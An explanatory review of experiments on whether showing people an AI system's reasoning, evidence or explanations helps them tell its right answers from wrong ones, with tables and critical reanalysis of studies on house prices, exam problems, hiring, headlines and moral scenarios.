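One group saw the system's predicted category and the evidence bearing on it. A second saw the same evidence but was not told which category it concerned. The third saw the evidence for all three categories, labelled by category, but no prediction. The researchers chose six houses that the system categorised correctly and six that it got wrong.

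| What people saw | Agreed with the system when it was right | Agreed with it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82% | 74% |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 59% | 54% |
| Evidence for all three categories | 76% | 53% |

People who saw the prediction agreed with it most of the time whether it was right or wrong, and only about 8 percentage points more often when it was right. This gap was 22 points for people who saw evidence for all categories, which is much closer to appropriate reliance. The middle group had the smallest gap, under 5 points. Hiding the prediction made these people agree with the system less often but did little to help them tell when it was right.

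Comments from a separate sample of 95 people help explain the difference. Those who saw unlabelled evidence often ignored it and judged the price from the house's features, apparently because they couldn't tell which price the evidence supported. Those who saw evidence for every category used it more, and some noticed when two categories had almost equal support. Le and colleagues suggest that the explanation-only design succeeded with the meals because the step from fact to answer was more obvious there.

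Showing people evidence on every option can still mislead them. For one house, the evidence strongly favoured a medium price and counted against a high one. Everyone who saw that evidence chose medium, but the true price was high.

The quality of people's judgments also improved only modestly. Le and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence in an answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The group with evidence for all categories scored 0.267, significantly better than the other groups' 0.290 and 0.295. But someone who was 50% confident in every answer would have scored 0.25, better than all three groups. The scores were poor partly because the test was deliberately difficult and the system was wrong half the time.

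A second experiment, reported in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), found no benefit. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that a person's income was above the median, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. Each participant judged four people and could earn up to £6 for accuracy. Unlike Le and colleagues, Kornowicz included a group that worked unaided. In the version closest to Miller's proposal, the arguments for and against a high income stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them.

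| Help | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant, so evaluative AI may have come last by chance. The groups with evidence took significantly longer than those without it, but did not score significantly better. Only 63% of participants with buttons opened the evidence in every round, but this can't fully explain the result, because the group that always had the evidence in view did not improve significantly either. A more basic problem was that the AI system scored 0.178 by itself, little better than unaided participants, so they had little to learn from it.

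People with equal scores may have decided in different ways. In Kornowicz's experiment, unaided participants mentioned about three of the person's characteristics when describing how they had decided, while those with the buttons mentioned 1.6, perhaps because they let the system do some of the weighing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) looks for such differences more precisely. In its experiment, 290 people judged whether a theme was present, either unaided, with a recommendation in one of three forms, or by exploring evidence without a recommendation. The researchers measured how well people distinguished cases with the theme from cases without it, and separately how ready they were to say it was present. Two people can both be right 70% of the time even if one keeps missing themes and the other keeps seeing themes that aren't there. An interface could push people towards either error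 without changing their overall accuracy.

### What made reasons usable

The meal facts were shorter than the full traces, but brevity alone was not enough, since the failed rationales were also short and shaded words added nothing to read. None of these experiments compared long and short versions of the same reasoning from the same model with the answer withheld, so they don't show how much length matters by itself.

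A better predictor is whether people could see which option a reason supported. The fact about avocados led people straight to the meal with avocado in it, and the evidence about house prices helped when each piece had a price category attached. People struggled with unlabeled bars, shaded words that didn't show which option they supported, and the list of what Apollo and Baldur were gods of. Training may help people connect reasons to options. According to Kornowicz, a 2020 follow-up by Lai and colleagues on tutorials for spotting fake reviews found that explanations alone did help people, and that recommendations added nothing.

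The reason also has to contain something true that the person doesn't already know or wouldn't have noticed. Gajos and Mamykina could guarantee that their facts were true because they wrote them. Kornowicz's system drew its evidence from characteristics that participants could already see, and weighed them only slightly better than people did. Guo, Ustun and Hullman's proof implies that such evidence can help only by making a pattern easier to see.

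Under these conditions, a usable reason works much like an answer. When people compare two meals, one true fact about avocados nearly settles the choice, and anyone who thinks it through will choose the meal a recommendation would have named. If the fact is wrong or irrelevant, they may well choose wrongly, as everyone did with the misleading house. Withholding the answer therefore offers limited protection against a system's errors. In the meal experiments, however, it left people to draw the conclusion themselves, and those who did remembered more afterwards.

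## What reasoning adds when the answer is shown beside it

People who see an AI system's reasoning usually see its answer too, and the reasoning can change their decisions in two ways. It can persuade them to accept more answers, both right and wrong, or it can help them discriminate, so that they accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Suppose half the answers are right, and people who see only the answers accept 60% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. If these figures rise to 75% and 65% when people also see the reasoning, it has persuaded them without helping them discriminate. If the figures change to 70% and 40%, people accept no more answers than before, but more of the answers they accept are right.

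When right and wrong answers are equally common, the average of the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers measures how readily people accept answers, and the gap between the rates measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the example, persuasion raises the average from 55% to 70% but leaves the gap at 10 points, while discrimination widens the gap to 30 points and leaves the average at 55%.

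### Exam problems that people could not check

Palod and colleagues wanted the explanation to matter in their test, so they took problems from JEE Advanced, a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, and recruited high-school graduates. The graduates knew enough science to follow an argument but rarely enough to solve the problem. One problem is to evaluate the integral of x² cos x ÷ (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, with four options to choose from.

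Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and the others also saw the trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation arguing for and against it. For the integral, the trace contains a shortcut, a second derivation of the shortcut as a check, and the rest of the integration line by line. The summary replaces most of that working with the phrase "after performing the necessary calculations". To argue against the answer, the two-sided explanation lists slips that a solver might make, such as mistaking an even function for an odd one. It doesn't identify an actual slip, since the answer was right and there was none.

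| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% | 15.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 21.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 16.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 20.8 |

The paper's main measures are less direct. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, so it equals 100% minus false trust. Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. Because the AI was right exactly half the time, the two together give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

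wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

The trace had a precision of 57.9% and a recall of 76.0%, which gives 76.0 × 42.1 ÷ 57.9, or about 55%. This differs from the direct count of 54% above because the paper's tables don't match exactly.

Palod and colleagues' abstract calls traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" and says only the two-sided explanation really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support what they say about traces. People who saw the trace accepted about 15 points more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and no more of the wrong ones. The gap was as wide as with the two-sided explanation, and both groups judged about 60% of the answers correctly. "Persuasive but not informative" fits the one-sided explanation better, since the group that saw it accepted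 the most wrong answers. But that group's acceptance still rose more for right answers (14 points) than for wrong ones (4 points).

According to the paper's introduction, traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But in the results, false trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, and was 41.9% with the trace.

People reached the same accuracy with the trace and the two-sided explanation, but in different ways. The trace group accepted more answers overall. The two-sided group accepted the same share of answers as people who saw only the answer (57.3%), but it accepted about 7 percentage points more of the right answers and 7 points fewer of the wrong ones. This difference would matter when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

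These results rest on about a hundred judgments of wrong answers per group. Palod and colleagues tested each group only against the two-sided group, so they left out the most interesting comparison, between the answer-only group and the others. The two-sided group judged significantly more answers correctly than the answer-only group (p = .032) and accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than the one-sided group (p = .017). The two-sided group did not differ significantly from the trace group in accuracy (p = .93) or in the wrong answers accepted (p = .14).

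The missing comparison between the trace and the answer alone can be roughly reconstructed. The odds of a correct judgment were 0.72 times as high with the answer alone as with the two-sided explanation, and 1.01 times as high with the trace. Compared with the answer alone, the trace therefore multiplied the odds by 1.01 ÷ 0.72 = 1.40, and the two-sided explanation multiplied them by 1 ÷ 0.72 = 1.39. There is about as much reason to think the trace helped people discriminate as to think the two-sided explanation did.

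The evidence for either is weak. The paper reports 15 such comparisons, apparently without adjusting for their number. A simpler calculation in its appendix gives the two-sided group an advantage of 7.3 points over the answer-only group, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

### How a trace might help someone who cannot follow it

Participants may have used traces to judge problems they couldn't solve by noticing when a trace was hard to make sense of. After each problem, those who had seen some form of reasoning said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When they called a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, compared with 35.6% when they called it unhelpful. For summaries, the figures were 77.3% and 25.0%. The gap was much smaller for the two-sided explanation, at 59.7% and 50.9%.

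These ratings were weakly related to whether the answer was correct. The AI was wrong in about 56% of the cases in which people called the trace unhelpful and about 45% of those in which they called it helpful, as calculated from the acceptance, accuracy and false-trust rates that Palod and colleagues report. An unhelpful rating was therefore slightly better than chance as a sign of a wrong answer, but a helpful rating was of little use, because people who gave one accepted nearly every answer and judged only 55.8% of the answers correctly.

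The order of the questions weakens the 51-point difference in acceptance as evidence that the reasoning drove the decisions. Participants judged the answer first and then rated the reasoning. Someone who had just rejected an answer, for whatever reason, would be unlikely to praise the argument for it.

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants also said how well they knew each problem. On problems they couldn't solve, they judged 46.7% of the answers correctly when shown only the answer and 58.9% when also shown the trace, the highest of the five groups. On problems they thought they could solve given time, the two-sided explanation group did best at 64.0%, compared with 61.7% for the trace group and 51.8% for the summary group. When people said they already knew the answer, those who saw no reasoning did best at 80.0%, compared with 63.6% for the trace group and 61.5% for the two-sided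 group. Perhaps the extra text made some of them doubt what they knew. But Palod and colleagues chose problems that few participants would know, so these last figures probably come from few judgments.

### More acceptance without better judgment

In most other experiments, people have shown less discrimination than the trace group did. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists eight earlier experiments in which people decided more accurately with an AI system's explanations than on their own, but in every one the AI alone would have done better still. One of the eight is Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, in which even random shading raised accuracy. When the AI is much better than the person, anything that makes people follow it raises their accuracy.

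The arithmetic is easy to see with a task like that of Palod and colleagues, in which people accept or reject each answer:

accuracy = share of answers that are right × right answers accepted + share that are wrong × wrong answers rejected

If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, accuracy would have been 58.9% with the answer alone, 66.2% with the two-sided explanation and 70.8% with the one-sided explanation. So the explanation that led people to accept the most wrong answers would have beaten the one that led them to accept the fewest. Of course, accepting everything would have given 90%. (People would probably trust a better system more, so this is an illustration and not a forecast.)

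Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered LSAT questions. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases. For the LSAT questions, it was an argument of at most two sentences. The arguments for correct options were based on a preparation book. The book didn't explain the wrong options, so one of the researchers wrote equally confident arguments for those.

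Some groups saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the recommendation and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended label reached 88%. The LSAT and book reviews followed the same pattern, with no significant gain from explanations. Highlighting the evidence for both labels didn't help significantly either.

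The flat averages combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations of the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, people who saw an explanation scored about 5 points higher when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to human readers. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so a few blatant errors could have led them to rely on the AI less.

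Two differences help reconcile these results with the trace result. First, people in the comparison group already had a confidence score, which flagged some of the doubtful recommendations, so an explanation had less to add. Palod and colleagues' answer-only group had no such signal and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Second, a long trace has many more places where a reader could notice a problem than a two-sentence argument for an LSAT option.

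It is still unclear whether a confidence score helps people more than an explanation does. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes after reading a fluent explanation, and 37.5% after seeing only the model's estimate of its chance of being right. The first version of their paper was titled *The Persuasion Paradox*. In August 2026 they replaced it with a revision that reported no significant difference in error-catching among the four kinds of support (p = .055) and dropped the word "persuasion". The result is still suggestive, but it doesn't support a claim as strong as the original title's.

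Explanations can also raise acceptance without being especially persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations increased reliance on the AI's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. The researchers expected accuracy to fall as the style became more persuasive, but it did not change significantly (p = .44). In an exploratory analysis, the more persuasive styles seemed to make people worse at telling the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. People received feedback after every decision, as with the book reviews, but this was not enough to make the explanations useful.

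Palod and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that people relied more on language models' answers to general-knowledge questions, both correct and incorrect, when the answers came with explanations.

### When the reader knows something the model does not

In all these experiments, the model had at least as much information about the case as the person did, but at work people often know something the model doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested the effect of showing people the model's reasoning in that situation. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and predict whether each of 40 candidates would be hired, using ten past decisions as a guide.

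For the first 20 candidates, participants saw ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For the other 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the largest influence on the true outcomes. The researchers told participants that the AI never had this rating. They set up the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the extra rating and less accurate than people with it. Participants decided alone, then again after seeing the AI's recommendation, and earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. They received no feedback between rounds.

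One group saw only the recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. Another saw brief reasoning with one argument, and a third saw extensive reasoning with three. Both versions were summaries that the researchers produced by prompting a model to shorten reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt for the extensive version called for three reasons that supported the decision, and the prompt for the brief version ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". Chen and colleagues note that a model's reasoning naturally contains signs of doubt, which might help people judge when to defer. The prompts probably removed many of those signs, so the experiment is a better test of tidy summaries than of raw traces.

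| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement, with private knowledge | Gain in accuracy from private knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

When people were shown the personality rating, those who also saw reasoning agreed with the AI about 4 points more often than those who did not (p < .001 for both versions). Their accuracy also improved less. The length of the reasoning made little difference to agreement. Agreement here measures reliance, although Chen and colleagues call it "trust", because they used a trust questionnaire only before the task.

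An example from the experiment suggests why the reasoning was hard to resist. The candidate had an education rating of 1 and an experience rating of 3. The reasoning was that the employer had rejected someone with the same experience and much better education, so hiring this candidate would be hard to justify. This was sensible given the two ratings the model had. But the ten past decisions included two candidates with identical ratings for education and experience, one hired and one rejected. Education and experience alone therefore didn't determine the decisions, and the missing personality rating may have made the difference. Even a careful reader couldn't have seen this from the argument alone, because it left out the relevant information.

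Some of the apparent loss comes from a higher starting point, so the smaller gains don't necessarily mean worse decisions. Each gain is the accuracy on the last 20 candidates minus the accuracy on the first 20, so it also shrinks if reasoning helps people with the first 20. Chen and colleagues report that it did help there, modestly, because people relied more on an AI that was better than they were.

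The agreement rates allow a rough estimate of how much reasoning lowered accuracy on the candidates for whom people had private knowledge. With extensive reasoning, the gain was 3.2 points smaller than with none (18.2 − 15.0), and agreement on the first 20 candidates was 2.0 points higher (90.7 − 88.7). If reasoning only made people agree more often, it could have raised accuracy on those 20 by at most 2.0 points, and only if the AI was right every time they newly agreed. That leaves a loss of at least 1.2 points where people had private knowledge. The same calculation for brief reasoning gives a loss of at least 0.7 points. These minimums would be too high if reasoning also helped people reject some of the AI's early mistakes, and they don't account for chance differences between the groups.

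"Crowds out" is a strong phrase for this result, because people who saw extensive reasoning still kept about four-fifths of the gain that others got from their private knowledge (15.0 ÷ 18.2). The experiment does show that the same increase in agreement with the AI can help when the AI has as much information as the person and hurt when it has less. Telling people about the information the AI lacked did not fully protect them.

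### Reasons to reject an idea

Hiring outcomes in that experiment followed a formula, but many real decisions involve taste or judgment, and a written rationale may influence people more in those cases. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds ventures with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 real submissions to a competition on health equity. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail a submission, and that recommendation with a written rationale.

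When GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on an objective criterion, which evaluators could check against the application, adding a rationale made no significant difference. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. Experts were no less susceptible than other evaluators. Mouse-tracking data showed that evaluators who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for failure were more likely to overrule it, particularly when they had a rationale. Close reading may have exposed weak reasons, or evaluators who already disagreed may have looked for reasons to support their view.

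Greater compliance did not bring better decisions. In a later conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), the same team reported that evaluators made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, but that adding rationales brought no further improvement. According to the team's latest account, an abstract that the seminar series TECHNIS published for a November 2026 talk, bare recommendations improved decisions, as judged against an independent expert benchmark, but recommendations with rationales did not.

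According to the abstract, the difference came from rejections. Evaluators were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject when it came with reasons, so they turned down many more submissions that the experts thought worth advancing. They also made fewer productive overrides, in which a person correctly overrules the AI. The experts' judgments are opinions, since nobody knows which of these ideas would have succeeded. But every group was compared with the same judgments, so the comparison can show that the rationales moved evaluators away from the experts' view.

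Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the experiment, puts agreement with the AI at 54% among evaluators who never saw its recommendations and at roughly 75% among those who did, with or without a rationale. If these second-hand figures are right, the recommendation accounted for nearly all of the rise in overall agreement. The rationale mainly affected which recommendations people followed, and it did the most to increase agreement with recommendations to reject.

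## What happens when the reasoning is flawed or contradicts the answer

Experiments with flawed reasoning have found that people follow neither the answer alone nor the reasoning alone. Damaging the reasoning affects how people respond, but they don't always drop an answer when the reasoning supports a different one, although few of the experiments test that case.

### False reasons for a wrong label

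Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured how much more a wrong true-or-false label affects people's beliefs when a false reason accompanies it. Their 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise each rating, which gave 11,780 observations. Some participants saw only the label. Others also saw a reason, which GPT-3, an early language model, had generated by completing a phrase such as "This is false because". Everyone saw both right and wrong labels. The reasons always supported the label, so the experiment doesn't test what people do when the two conflict.

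The paper's regression implies these average ratings after the feedback:

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right label with a reason | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label with a false reason | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Replacing a correct label with a wrong one raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01. Adding a false reason to the wrong label moved belief another 0.25 points in each case. This comparison makes the label look stronger relative to the reason, because flipping a label replaces a message with its opposite, while adding a reason only adds a message. Flipping both the label and the reason moved belief by 1.03 points for false headlines and 1.41 for true ones. That is 0.32 and 0.40 more than flipping the label alone, so the label's effect was still more than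 twice the reason's.

The much larger effects that the paper's text gives for true headlines, −1.72 for the wrong label and −0.72 for the added reason, are interaction terms. They measure how much the effect on true headlines differs from the effect on false ones, not the effect on true headlines itself. In the experiment's second half, 610 people rated trivia statements. Wrong labels moved their belief by 1.19 and 1.38 points, and false reasons had no significant additional effect.

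According to the title, deceptive explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones. Headline ratings moved by an average of 0.68 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one. Many people's first ratings may have been roughly right, leaving less for an honest explanation to change.

The quality of the reasons also had some effect on belief. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. For example, "Vaccine factories emit greenhouse gases" is an invalid reason to believe a headline that blames the climate crisis mainly on vaccine production, because the statement could be true and the headline still false. People believed false headlines significantly less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (a coefficient of −0.35, p = .02). For true headlines, validity made no significant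 difference. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the analysis supposedly covered only ratings made with an explanation, but its table lists all 11,780 ratings.

People who said they trusted AI moved further towards a wrong label. Their trust made no significant difference to how much further a false reason moved them, which suggests that people judged the reason partly on its merits. Even so, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a deceptive explanation. High scores on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers did not significantly protect people from this.

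### Reasons that don't support the verdict

A stricter test is to keep the verdict and give a reason that doesn't support it. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked 300 Americans to rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly incorrect) to 10 (certainly correct), before and after seeing the verdict of a supposed AI fact-checker. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict, a second also saw plausible arguments from ChatGPT, and a third saw the verdict with implausible reasons. Some of these reasons were vague, some were irrelevant (mentioning cats when the statement was about people), and some supported the opposite conclusion.

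Averaged over the ten statements, the results were as follows.

| What people saw | Moved towards the verdict | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 57.5% | 24.3% |
| Verdict with implausible reasons | 59.6% | 24.9% |
| Verdict with plausible reasons | 68.8% | 35.2% |

The verdict influenced people about as much when it came with implausible reasons as when it came with none. People did notice the poor reasons, since 42% of those who saw them complained in their comments about the quality of the advice. They seem to have discounted the reasons but not the verdict. Sergeeva and colleagues don't separate reasons that supported the opposite conclusion from vague and irrelevant ones, so their results don't show the effect of direct contradiction alone. They also had no group that rated the statements twice without advice, so some of the change in ratings may have come from people reconsidering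 on their own.

Plausible reasons added about 11 points to both measures, which could matter a lot when opinion is divided. Before the advice, the average rating was on the correct side for three of the five statements that received a wrong verdict. The bare verdict moved none of these three averages to the wrong side, the verdict with implausible reasons moved one, and the verdict with plausible reasons moved all three.

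Plausible reasons can also fail to persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest had been winners or losers. Some received "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who received no explanation, and participants generally kept to their own intuitions. Most people have some intuition about whether a song is good, but fewer have one about an obscure medical claim.

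### Explanations that refute their own answer

Language models sometimes contradict themselves without an experimenter arranging it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. Contradictions made some of them suspicious. One participant saw ChatGPT date Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, checked the individual facts over three more rounds of questions, and reached the right answer. Checking sources also seemed to help, since it preceded 7 of the 11 cases in which someone answered correctly after ChatGPT had gone wrong. Sixteen people are too few to establish any of this, and Kim and colleagues used the sessions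 to decide what to test.

In a follow-up experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers. For each question, they saw a prepared response from a fictional model called Theta. The response gave a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
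|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

With a bare answer, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible. People chose the right answer less than 50% of the time without help in the pilot, and 67.2% of the time when Theta gave it as a bare answer. An explanation added another 11 points. The first increase is a rough estimate and probably exaggerated, because the questions were picked for low scores in a pilot of only 50 people, and scores on them would tend to be higher if they were asked again.

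Explanations also raised agreement with wrong answers, though by less (4.6 points). They satisfied people about equally whether the answer was right or wrong. Without sources, explanations reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28% for right answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones. They also raised confidence in both cases.

Sources were more useful. On their own, they increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users can't count on elsewhere. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong and sources were available, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Those who clicked may have been more careful or doubtful to begin with.

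Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta's answer was yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under half. Another response listed skin as having a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

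People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not (p = .002). The researchers planned this comparison in advance as an additional analysis, but they didn't add contradictions at random, so the three questions with contradictory explanations may have differed from the other nine in ways that affected agreement. When wrong answers had no explanation, people agreed with them 73.2% of the time, averaged over responses with and without sources. A contradiction therefore seems to have removed the explanation's persuasive effect without reducing agreement much below the level for answers with no explanation.

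About seven in ten people gave an answer that the text they were shown ruled out. Of the results in these experiments, this comes closest to showing people following the answer and disregarding the reasoning. Some of them may not have read as far as the figures, and others may have already believed the wrong answer, as most people in the pilot did.

Sun and colleagues deliberately assigned flawed rationales, though with only 68 participants. People accepted the system's answer 94% of the time when its rationale was correct and 86% of the time when it was flawed. The drop was small, but people may still have noticed the flaws. Many participants described using the rationale to check the model's logic, and someone who spots that it puts Miami in California can still sensibly accept the answer.

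The same experiment added a sentence about certainty to some rationales. Participants accepted 96% of the answers when that sentence expressed strong certainty, 91% when there was no such sentence, and 84% when it expressed hesitation. A sentence with no bearing on the question changed acceptance by 12 points, compared with 8 points for a flaw in the argument. Showing the rationale at once, after a delay or at the press of a button made no significant difference, but each group had only 22 or 23 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The paper's discussion also claims that incorrect rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale, but the data can't support this because every condition included a rationale.

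### Flawed arguments about moral scenes

*Critical or Compliant?*, an experiment by Park and colleagues on moral scenarios, is an obvious source for the view that the verdict influences people more than the reasoning does. Each participant saw a picture with a short description, a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour shown was acceptable, and the model's verdict. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system with similar judgments. A verdict counted as right if it matched the label in a published collection of scenarios, where the labels reflect what the annotators generally thought.

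| Reasoning | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Agreement, right verdict | Agreement, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 |

Agreement averaged 2.6 points higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. Compared with clean reasoning, flawed reasoning lowered agreement by about 1 point when the verdict was right and by 0.1 when it was wrong. Trust and agreement had a correlation of 0.82.

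The 2.6 points mix the system's influence with the participants' own moral views, so they don't show that the verdict moved people more than the reasoning did. Participants could look at the picture and judge the behaviour for themselves, and the right verdicts were by definition the ones most people would probably reach. Someone who thinks an act is cruel will agree with a verdict of "unacceptable" without having been influenced by it. Park and colleagues could not separate the two effects because they did not ask for an opinion before showing the verdict, or include a group that saw no verdict. The fall of about 1 point is better evidence of influence, because the scenario's label and the verdict were right in both cases and only the reasoning got worse.

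The verdict also affected whether people reported errors in the reasoning. In clean reasoning, where annotators had found no gap or contradiction, people reported an error 4% of the time when the verdict was right and 27% of the time when it was wrong. Some of the error reports for wrong verdicts may have been reasonable, since an argument for a wrong conclusion must go wrong somewhere.

A wrong verdict mainly made people more likely to report an error in the reasoning, whether or not there was one. They could still tell flawed reasoning from clean about as well as when the verdict was right. With a right verdict, they reported an error 51 points more often for contradictions than for clean reasoning (55 − 4). With a wrong verdict, the difference was 55 points (82 − 27). For invented details, the difference was 47 points with a right verdict and 51 with a wrong one, and for missing steps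 it was 27 and 21.

Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice. Across both kinds of verdict, people reported an error in 39% of arguments with a missing step, compared with 69% with a contradiction and 66% with an invented detail. Unlike a contradiction, a missing step isn't visible in the text, so readers can notice it only by working out what should be there. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in six models' own reasoning about such scenes.

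People who missed a flaw trusted the system about as much as those who read reasoning without flaws (3.12 against 3.23), while people who noticed one trusted it much less (1.99). Spotting a flaw may lower trust, but people who already disagreed with the verdict may also have gone looking for a flaw. The paper notes that detection was measured, not assigned. In 27.5% of the cases with a missing step, participants overlooked the flaw and also reported high agreement or trust. The figures for contradictions and invented details were 14.5% and 13.0%. An appendix table gives 42% and 35% for missing steps under right and wrong verdicts, which is inconsistent with an overall rate of 27.5%, so the exact size of this group is doubtful.

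Confident wording lowered the share of people who reported an error from 47.0% with neutral wording to 40.5%, but left agreement and trust about the same. Park and colleagues interpret the drop as people scrutinizing the reasoning less. However, their percentages appear to include reasoning without flaws, because the average for the three kinds of flaw alone would be about 58%. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. The lack of an effect on trust also fits poorly with the experiment with 68 people, in which a statement of certainty raised both trust and acceptance. That statement was a separate sentence about the model's own certainty, which is harder to overlook than scattered words like "clearly".

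### Wrong reasons for right advice

Measuring whether people accept advice can make a bad explanation look harmless, because people who accept correct advice score well however poor the explanation was. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a "misinformation effect" in a study of 160 people. Incorrect explanations that accompanied correct advice led people to pick up flawed reasoning, and the effects continued after they stopped working with the AI.

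A chatbot asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 might give the correct answer, 21, but explain it with a method of subtracting digits that happens to work for this pair. A student who copies 21 gets this problem right, but goes wrong when trying the method on the next pair of numbers without the chatbot. Gajos and Mamykina found that people could learn from a true fact about nutrition and apply it to later meals, and false facts are probably no harder to learn.

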